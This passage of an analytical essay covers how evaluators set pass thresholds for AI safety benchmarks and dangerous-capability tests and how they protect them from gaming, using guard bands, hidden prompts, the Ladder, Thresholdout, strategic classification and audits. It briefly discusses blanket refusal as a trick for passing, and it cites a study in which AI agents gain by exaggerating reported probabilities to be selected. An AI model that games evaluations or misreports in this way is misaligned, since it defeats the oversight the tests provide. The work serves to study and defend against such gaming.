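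When evaluators test a system repeatedly, a single limit can make its grade flip back and forth by chance. A household thermostat avoids this by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. An evaluator could similarly give a system a grade of Good only after 20 violations or fewer, and take it away only after a result above 30.

The table compares this with a single limit of 30 over many retests of a system that doesn't change.

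| True violation rate | Single limit: share of time rated Good | Single limit: retests that change the grade | Two limits: share of time rated Good | Two limits: retests that change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 2% | 98% | 2% |
| 2.5% | 87% | 23% | 58% | 15% |
| 3% | 55% | 50% | 7% | 6% |
| 3.5% | 22% | 35% | 0.5% | 1% |

Using two limits hardly affects a system with a 2% violation rate, but it prevents a system with a 3.5% rate from holding a Good by luck nearly a quarter of the time. A developer also gains less from removing one or two violations just before a retest, because a system outside the band needs a clearly better result to enter it.

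The drawback is that a system's grade now depends on its previous grade. If two systems have 25 violations each but only one was already rated Good, they get different grades, which favours established developers over new ones. A developer may also work hard to enter the band and then let quality slip. A system that slips to 3% keeps its Good rating for about two more retests on average, so the rule works only if retests are frequent and a substantially new model has to qualify for the band as a new entrant.

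For dangerous capabilities, weak evidence should be enough to impose safeguards, and the developer should need strong evidence to remove them. Otherwise a developer could run one test after another until a low result allowed it to release its model.

### Randomised thresholds

An evaluator could also set the acceptance limit at random, say to a whole number from 20 to 30, after the developer has submitted its system. A developer who can set its result exactly would stop at 25 violations if it knew the limit was 25. With a random limit, a system with 25 violations passes only 55% of the time. Each violation removed adds nine percentage points until the count reaches 20, so the developer has a reason to keep reducing violations.

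Most AI developers can't set a result exactly, and for them the random limit mainly adds noise:

| True violation rate | Fixed limit of 25 | Random limit from 20 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89.0% pass | 84.2% pass |
| 3.5% | 4.6% pass | 7.3% pass |

The fixed limit passes more safe systems and fewer unsafe ones. The case for randomising is stronger when scores contain little error and people can control them precisely, as the loan officers could. Even then, the evaluator must not draw a new limit for each attempt. If it does, the 3.5% system has a 32% chance of passing within five attempts, compared with 21% under the fixed limit.

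Randomisation is also hard to defend to a developer that failed with 25 violations while a rival passed with 26. The evaluator would have to record the draw in a way that outsiders can check later, because otherwise it could choose a convenient limit and call it random. The method is least suitable for legal duties, since companies need to know in advance what the law requires of them.

### Several indicators instead of one

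ISO/IEC restricts its guide to items that can be represented by a single measurable quantity with essentially one true value, such as the length of a gauge block. A chatbot's safety covers many hazards, so the evaluator has to decide how to combine them.

An average lets strengths offset weaknesses. A chatbot that violates the standard in 1% of responses on eleven hazards and in 20% on the twelfth averages 2.6%. It therefore meets a 3% limit, even though it gives harmful answers to a fifth of questions about a hazard such as weapons. A developer judged on the average will make whichever improvements are easiest. If the chatbot must meet the limit on every hazard separately, the developer has to work on the worst one.

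Requiring a system to pass every indicator makes false rejections more likely. With 1,000 prompts and a limit of 30 failures for each of twelve hazards, a system with a true failure rate of 2% on every hazard passes all twelve 86% of the time. At 2.5%, it passes all twelve only 18% of the time, although an average over the same 12,000 prompts would almost always pass it. If a guard band lowers each limit to 20, the 2% system passes all twelve only about once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who wants separate limits therefore needs many more prompts per hazard, or has to reserve the strict limits for the most serious hazards.

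Separate requirements resist gaming best when the trick that improves one indicator damages another. For example, a developer cannot pass by blanket refusal if the rule limits both the violation rate and the over-refusal score. Limits on twelve different violation rates would give much less protection, because refusing more improves them all. Averaging the violation rate and the over-refusal score would be weaker than limiting each separately, but it would avoid failing an otherwise good system for missing one limit by a fraction of a point.

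On capability tests, a cautious evaluator should treat a model as over the threshold if any one test raises the alarm. Suppose each of five independent tests has a 50% chance of detecting a model that is over the threshold, and wrongly raises the alarm for 5% of models under it.

| Rule for declaring a crossing | Dangerous models detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test | 97% | 23% |
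| At least three tests | 50% | 0.1% |
| All five tests | 3% | almost none |

Amazon counts a model as over the threshold only if it shows two kinds of uplift, which is a mild version of the last row. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to base decisions on several evaluations and other evidence, but acknowledges that it is still unclear which combination shows that a model has crossed a threshold. That advice guards against relying on one faulty test, but a company can still decide afterwards how much each result counts unless it writes down its rule before testing.

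### Warning levels below a dangerous capability

A margin for dangerous capabilities has to lie below the real limit, because a high score is the bad result. It has to cover random error, any improvement in the model between tests, and the chance that the testers failed to bring out its best performance.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an illustrative draft for a hypothetical company, contains a threshold precise enough to show the calculation. A model reaches its tier for cyberattacks when it can solve, half the time, challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Suppose that this time horizon doubles every six months, that the company tests every three months, that weak elicitation may halve the measured value, and that sampling error may halve it again. Then

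warning level = 8 ÷ (√2 × 2 × 2) ≈ 1.4 hours

The company should prepare its safeguards once it measures a horizon of 1.4 hours. Removing all the sampling error would raise the warning level only to 2.8 hours, so adding test tasks helps much less here than adding prompts does on the chatbot benchmark. Eliminating the elicitation gap would help the company about as much. The drawback of the margin is that many models will trigger the warning when they are still far from dangerous.

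Current texts differ in what their margins cover and in what follows from reaching them:

| Text | Form of the margin | Who sets its size | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | a safety margin in each decision about whether a risk is acceptable | the company, which must justify it to the AI Office | the company may proceed only if the risk is still acceptable |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | an alert threshold before each critical level | the company | further assessment and a response plan |
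| Anthropic, version 3.4 | possible earlier thresholds for automated research | not settled | lighter versions of the safeguards |

The EU's requirement is the broadest. Under the Code, whose text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the margin must allow for later gains in capability, weak elicitation, and safeguards that people get round or switch off. Companies must also act if they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. But the Code gives no figure or formula for the margin, which need only be "appropriate". METR's draft repeats the three sources of uncertainty and also doesn't specify the margin's size.

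Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are mainly meant to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress makes the "safety buffer" too small, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. It considers safeguard failure separately, when it judges the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

Reaching an alert threshold does not by itself oblige Google DeepMind to add safeguards. If the company judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, its response may include updating the alert threshold. That can be sensible, because a warning set at 1.4 hours will produce false alarms, but the same company sets the threshold, interprets the result and decides whether to change it. Under version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind planned a firmer response if a model reached an evaluation threshold before the safeguards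 were ready, which was either to pause or to add measures such as more precise warning tests. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes the new lower levels but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included an unquantified margin, allowing the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In version 3.4, Anthropic instead recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause catastrophic harm. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a confidence bound does, but outsiders have no confidence level for judging whether an argument is strong enough. For automated AI research, Anthropic adds that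 earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

A company can shrink an unspecified margin when a valuable model comes close to the limit. The Code makes this harder to hide, because the company must give the AI Office details of the margins it used and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A company could commit itself further by also publishing the calculation, including its assumptions about growth, elicitation and error. Outsiders could then check those assumptions against later models, and the company would have to explain which assumption had changed before it moved the warning level.

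## Protecting the measurement behind the threshold

A guard band does little good if a filter lowers a chatbot's measured violation rate by two percentage points without lowering the real one. The evaluator then has to protect the score itself. Most ways of doing this limit what developers can learn about the test or reduce what they gain by exploiting it.

### Hidden prompts and counted attempts

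MLCommons hides half of AILuminate's prompts so that developers can't train on them, but developers still learn something about them from every official result. A developer that adds a filter and sees its violation rate fall learns that the filter works on the hidden prompts. After many rounds of this, its chatbot may respond safely to those prompts much more often than to real users' questions.

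Replacing the prompts makes knowledge of the old ones useless, but the new set may be easier or harder. The evaluator can check by running a few unchanged systems on both sets. Suppose one system fails on 2% of 12,000 old prompts and 2.4% of 12,000 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 0.19 points, so the new set is probably harder, and keeping the limit at 3% would make the test stricter.

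An evaluator can also fix the number of attempts, or lower the limit to offset the extra ones. In the test with 1,000 prompts, a chatbot with a true violation rate of exactly 3% has a 3.3% chance of meeting a limit of 20 violations in one attempt, and about the same chance of meeting a limit of 17 at least once in five attempts on fresh prompts. A chatbot with a true rate of 2% passes 56% of the time with one attempt at the limit of 20, and more than 80% of the time with five attempts at the limit of 17.

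The evaluator can only set such a limit if it knows about every attempt. At the European bank, the official records kept only the last trial, so the loan officers' failed trials disappeared. An evaluator can prevent this by running every test itself, or by opening a log entry before each run starts, so that a missing result leaves a visible gap. The log should also count each variant of a model as an attempt, because a developer could otherwise test many variants, as Meta did with 27 on Arena.

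Even with a complete log, someone can still choose the analysis after seeing the data, and METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much that choice can matter. *Preregistration* means writing down the analysis before the test. A plan for a safety evaluation would specify the model version, the number of attempts per task, and how to treat refusals, cheating and crashed runs. If the test has an unforeseen fault, the evaluator has to depart from the plan and explain why, which is awkward but lets readers see the change.

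### The Ladder

In a machine learning contest, entrants predict the answers to a hidden test and a leaderboard shows their scores. Entrants can resubmit many times and use each score to adjust the next entry. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose publishing a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best. For violation rates, where lower is better, the algorithm works like this:

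1. Choose a step size, say half a percentage point, and start with no published rate.
2. Measure the violation rate of the new entry on the hidden prompts.
3. If it is lower than the published rate by more than the step, round it to the nearest step and publish it. The first entry always counts as an improvement.
4. Otherwise, show the old published rate again.

| Attempt | Measured rate (hidden from the developer) | Needed for a new score | Published rate |
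|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.62% | any result | 3.5% |
| 2 | 3.31% | below 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 3.08% | below 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 2.84% | below 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 2.71% | below 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 2.44% | below 2.5% | 2.5% |

An ordinary leaderboard would have shown the developer all six measured rates. Under the Ladder, the developer learns only that the change was not a clear improvement after attempts 2, 3 and 5.

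A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a variant that calculates the step from the data. It compares the new and old entries prompt by prompt and changes the score only if the improvement is more than one standard error. Suppose a new version fixes 15 of the old version's violations in 1,000 prompts and introduces 8 others. The violation rate falls by 0.7 percentage points, which is more than the standard error of 0.48, so the new score replaces the old one. If the new version had fixed only 10, the improvement of 0.2 points would have been less than the standard error of 0.42, and the old score would have stayed.

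This prevents an attacker from raising their score by combining lucky guesses. In a contest with 4,000 yes-or-no answers, an attacker who knows nothing about the subject could submit 400 sets of random guesses, keep those that score above half, and enter the majority vote of the sets they kept. By a rough calculation, this entry would score about 57% on an ordinary leaderboard, although its expected accuracy on new questions would be 50%. A developer could attack a safety benchmark in a similar way, by trying small filters at random and combining those that happened to lower the score.

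Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on 4,000 answers. The usual leaderboard soon badly overstated the attacker's accuracy, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range chance would explain. They also used the Ladder to recompute the ranking of a real contest on the platform Kaggle, with 1,785 usable submissions, and the ranking hardly changed. Entrants had overfitted little in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder doesn't harm honest entrants, but it doesn't show that the contest needed it.

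The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the simulated performance. With 12,000 prompts and 100 attempts, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees only that the published rate is within about 14 percentage points of the best true rate, at 95% confidence, which is useless for a 3% limit. The Ladder also publishes a lucky result if the luck is large enough, so it doesn't replace a long test or a limit on attempts.

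Entrants can weaken the measurement behind a threshold by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An evaluator that expects a developer to enter ten variants under different names would therefore need ten times as many prompts.

### The reusable holdout

Data analysts often set aside part of their data, called a *holdout*, to check conclusions that they drew from the rest. The check is only fair once, because an analyst who revises a conclusion after seeing the result has started to fit the holdout too. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe an algorithm, Thresholdout, that makes repeated checks safer by revealing less each time. Adapted to a safety benchmark with practice prompts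 and hidden prompts, it would follow these steps:

1. Measure the violation rate on both sets.
2. Compare the gap with a tolerance, say one percentage point, plus a little random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, report the practice rate, which the developer already knows.
4. If the gap is larger, report the hidden rate with some noise added, and take one unit from the developer's budget.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

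A developer that scored 1.5% on the practice prompts and 1.9% on the hidden ones would be told "1.5%" and learn almost nothing about the hidden set. If its hidden score were 2.9% instead, it would be told something like "3.0%" and know that it had fitted the practice prompts too closely. Developers that seldom overfit can ask a great many questions, since only overfitting uses up the budget.

Dwork and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with 10,000 traits and labels chosen by coin toss, so no rule could be right more than half the time. Their simulated analyst used a holdout to pick promising traits and then checked the combined rule on the same holdout. The rule scored over 63% accuracy on the ordinary holdout, while Thresholdout gave a figure close to the true 50%. In a second simulation, 20 traits carried information, and the analyst could still find a good rule with Thresholdout.

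These simulations used looser settings than the proof requires. Taken literally, the proof needs about 100 million hidden prompts to guarantee that ten answers are accurate to within one percentage point, even with a budget of one. The algorithm's tolerance is also dangerous near a cut-off. If a chatbot scored 2.5% on the practice prompts and 3.3% on the hidden ones, the algorithm would probably report 2.5%, and the chatbot would seem to meet a 3% limit. Evaluators could use the method for feedback during development, but they should keep a separate set of prompts for the grade.

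### Setting a cut-off that allows for gaming

Limits on feedback depend on developers knowing too little to game the test. Another approach assumes that they know the rule and tries to predict how they will respond. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who know the rule can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

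Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting the Contestant. The Contestant sees the rule and can change its features, but doing so reduces its payoff, so it does this only if acceptance is worth more than the loss. The Jury wants its decision to be correct for the Contestant's original features, so it chooses a rule that accounts for this response.

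Suppose that chatbots are judged on one feature, the violation rate, that the highest acceptable true rate is 3%, and that there is no measurement error. A contract is worth $50,000, and gaming costs a large developer $10,000 per tenth of a point, so it will game to lower its measured rate by up to half a point. With a published limit of 3%, large developers' chatbots with true rates up to 3.5% pass. If the Jury lowers the limit to 2.5%, only those with true rates up to 3% pass, as intended.

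Developers with rates between 2.5% and 3% pay for this accuracy. They already deserved to pass, but each now spends an average of $25,000 to lower its measured rate without making its users any safer. Under the old limit, only developers above 3% paid for gaming. Developers below 2.5% pay nothing under either limit.

Small developers may find gaming more expensive. If it costs them $20,000 per tenth, they can afford only a quarter of a point, and no single limit is right for both groups:

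| Published limit | Large developers pass with a true rate up to | Small developers pass with a true rate up to |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.25% |
| 2.75% | 3.25% | 3.0% |
| 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.75% |

The limit that suits large developers rejects small developers whose results fall between 2.75% and 3%, even though they meet the real requirement. An evaluator who knew how easily each developer could game the evaluation could set separate limits, but these would be difficult to defend, and every developer would have a reason to claim that its rivals could game the evaluation easily.

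With many features, the best rule is harder to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where the cost of a change is the price of the new features minus the value of the old ones, as with books. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, in general, no efficient method can find even a rule that small changes wouldn't improve, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

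A rule based on a rough estimate may be good enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, using a deliberately imprecise estimate of how hard it would be for spammers to change their messages. The method beat a standard classifier even when the simulated spammers did only a little gaming.

### Giving less weight to what is easy to fake

An evaluator can also keep a manipulable measure but react to it less. Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that the best rule is less sensitive to such data than the rule an analyst reaches by refitting to the latest results.

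A simple version of the problem shows why. The evaluator estimates quality as a weight β times the score, measuring everything from its average. Developers game more when the score counts for more, so

score = quality + β × skill at gaming

Suppose quality and skill at gaming vary independently, each with variance 1. The average squared error of the estimate is then (1 − β)² + β⁴.

| Rule | Weight β | Average squared error |
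|---|---|---|
| Fitted to old data, before anyone gamed the score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refitted until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best rule the evaluator can commit to | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |

The rule that worked on the old data becomes no better than having no information. Refitting the rule fixes most of this, and committing to a still lower weight helps a little more, but the evaluator must then keep to that weight. Once developers have responded to a weight of 0.59, a weight of about 0.74 fits the resulting data best, so a new analyst may well switch to it and bring back the gaming.

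Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) extends the problem to several features. The most accurate score gives some features less weight than their past record would justify, to discourage distortion, and gives others more so that the score is right on average. So a safety benchmark might give little weight to disclaimers, which a developer can add to every answer with almost no effort, and more to tests over long and varied conversations.

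Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested the general idea on people in Kenya. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, they built a smartphone app that imitated the apps digital lenders use to estimate creditworthiness from phone use. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and, in randomly chosen weeks, paid them to change a single habit, for example 3 shillings for each text sent. The responses showed how easily people could change each habit. Sending more texts was easy, getting other people to call was harder, and the people best at gaming found it 2.5 times as easy as the worst.

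In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for instance, that they had a high income. Björkegren and colleagues used two kinds of scoring rule. The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 US cents for each text sent, because richer people sent fewer. The robust rule allowed for the ease of changing this habit and deducted only 0.107 cents. Some participants saw the whole formula and others did not. The table gives the typical error in dollars across all the traits the app tried to guess:

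| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Robust | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Showing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%. The robust rule with its formula shown was only 8% worse than the standard rule with its formula hidden.

Each of the groups that saw a formula contributed fewer than 260 person-weeks of data, and phone use was a poor guide to income in the first place, explaining only about 2% of the variation. The payments also changed gradually with the prediction, so the experiment didn't test a cut-off. It does support the claim that a rule can withstand disclosure if its designer has measured what is easy to fake. (The study has gone through several versions, most recently as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), and these figures come from the 2020 one.)

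AI evaluators could measure how hard each indicator is to game by paying a team to lower it without making the model safer. Expert guesses might be a cheaper substitute. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how participants in their study would respond. The forecasters underestimated how hard gaming was, but their estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty.

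### How much to keep secret

In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer make an economic case for secrecy. In their model, an employer needs two tasks done, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer announces how much each task counts, the worker concentrates on the easier one. A worker who dislikes risk and can't tell which task will count for more hedges by working on both, but the employer has to compensate the worker for the uncertainty. Secrecy is most likely to be worth the extra pay when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker only slightly prefers one. By this logic, an evaluator who wants developers to work on all twelve hazards might keep secret which ones it will test most thoroughly.

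Secrecy may not last, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results, as Hardt and colleagues point out. The European bank's loan officers worked out the rule in a few trials. Once people discover a secret rule that was not designed to withstand gaming, it fails all at once, as the standard rule did in Kenya.

A secret test is also hard to contest. A developer that thinks the evaluator mislabelled 30 safe answers can't prove it without seeing them, and the MLCommons jailbreak test showed that such mistakes can be common. Other researchers can't reproduce the result. If nobody else can see the test, an evaluator that depends on developers for income can be lenient with little fear of discovery.

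Secrecy may matter most for the exact prompts, because a developer who knows them can train on them directly and game the test with little effort. Knowing the hazards, the scoring formula and the grade limits helps a developer much less. An evaluator can therefore hide the current prompts and publish the rest. When it replaces a set of prompts, it can publish the old set with the responses and labels so that outsiders can check its past work. To prove that it didn't alter the set afterwards, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompts before testing. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the prompts, but it would change if anyone edited a word.

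### Audits and the choice of evaluator

Lowering the limit from 3% to 2.5% penalised deserving developers for other developers' gaming. An audit can shift more of that penalty onto those who game. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues that audit risk is the lever this field has lacked.

Suppose in the earlier example that an auditor examines one developer in five and always detects gaming, and that a developer caught gaming loses $100,000. The expected penalty is $20,000, which reduces the expected gain from $50,000 to $30,000, so a large developer will now game at most 0.3 points instead of 0.5. If the auditor examines half of all developers, gaming no longer pays, and the evaluator can leave the limit at 3%. Real audits also accuse some honest developers, which is a reason to allow appeals.

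A penalty that grows with the size of the distortion works less well near a cut-off. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers AI agents that each report a probability to a platform, which selects those with the highest reports. Under a common penalty, the Brier score, an agent loses (*q* − *p*)² on average by reporting *q* instead of the true probability *p*. If selection is worth 0.04 on the same scale, an agent gains by exaggerating by less than 0.2 to get selected. Making the penalty 100 times as heavy reduces that limit to 0.02, but an agent just below the cut-off still gains by exaggerating enough to cross it.

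When an agent could cross the cut-off by misreporting, misreporting was its most profitable choice in 100% of cases without a penalty and 28% with a Brier score penalty. This fell to 0% when the mechanism also included an audited payment that cancelled the agent's gain from selection. These percentages describe the agents' incentives, not the behaviour of language models, and the last result holds only if the platform sets the payment correctly.

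An auditor of safety evaluations also needs access to company information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts check the safety claims of leading AI companies using non-public information, such as training processes, governance records and staff interviews. The auditors would choose their own measures rather than confirm the company's preferred ones. Companies could not seek out a lenient auditor, and anyone moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting the new job.

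The proposal has four assurance levels. Brundage and colleagues describe the first as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum. The second, a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more access and relies less on what companies say. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI or might sell audits, so they have a stake in the proposal, though that doesn't make their description of current practice wrong.

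Outside evaluators today usually receive much less access. Brundage and colleagues report that most of them rely on public information and products. When a company grants more access, it does so through a private contract and can strongly influence the timing, the scope and whether the results are published. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, needed OpenAI's approval.

A company can separate the people who test a model from the people who build it, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends. This helps with wishful thinking, but both groups still have the same employer. The strongest evidence for using outsiders comes from New York's schools, where grading by teachers from other schools almost eliminated the score inflation that remained after the ban on re-scoring.

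A developer that can choose among evaluators and publish only the best result gains as much as it would from retakes. With three evaluators and the 1,000-prompt test, a chatbot with a true rate of 3.5% has a 53% chance of at least one pass, compared with 22% for a single test. Assigning evaluators at random would prevent this.

Rotating evaluators every few years would make it harder for an evaluator to grow too close to a client. But a new evaluator may be better or worse at elicitation, so a change in the score might reflect the evaluator instead of the model. The old and new evaluators should therefore both test the same model before the handover.

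### Checking grades against later incidents

An evaluator can check whether its grades are meaningful by comparing them with what happens after release. Using counts of reported incidents for this comparison can reward careless monitoring. Suppose one company detects and reports 8 of the 10 harmful incidents its chatbot causes, while another detects and reports 6 of 20. The first chatbot would have the worse record even though it is safer.

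A random sample of real conversations avoids this problem if the same reviewers judge every chatbot. They would need to review about 3,800 risky conversations per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harmful-answer rates of 2% and 3%. If only one conversation in 1,000 is risky, finding that many would require searching about 3.8 million conversations per chatbot. An automatic filter could do most of the searching, but any risky conversations it missed would be missing from the sample.

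It is most useful to compare the outcomes of systems just inside a limit with the outcomes their scores predict, as with the European bank's loans. If chatbots just inside the Good band cause more harm than their violation rates predict, while those in the middle of the band do not, the evaluator has reason to suspect gaming or repeated testing near the limit.

Because AI systems change often, Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding include the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions are no longer met. A safety grade could likewise expire when the developer releases a new version or adds new tools, or when the rate of harm in real conversations moves outside the range the grade implied.

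### Which methods are borrowed

AI evaluators already use some of these methods, but the best evidence that they work often comes from other fields:

| Method | Best evidence | Status in AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompts | MLCommons' experience with AILuminate | in use, though use alone doesn't show how much gaming it prevents |
| Criteria set in advance | Amazon's study of help with weapons | tried |
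| The Ladder | simulated attack and a Kaggle contest | borrowed |
| Reusable holdout | simulations | borrowed |
| Cut-offs and weights that allow for gaming | theory, spam data and the Kenyan experiment | borrowed |
| Outside scorers | New York's exams | in use, usually with limited access |
| Checks against outcomes | loan defaults | mostly borrowed |

A benchmark organisation could test the borrowed methods without recruiting many developers. For each developer, it could give exact scores during practice on six of the twelve hazards, chosen at random, and use the Ladder for the other six. It would then test every chatbot on fresh prompts. If exact feedback encourages overfitting, the gap between practice and fresh scores should be wider for the hazards with exact scores.
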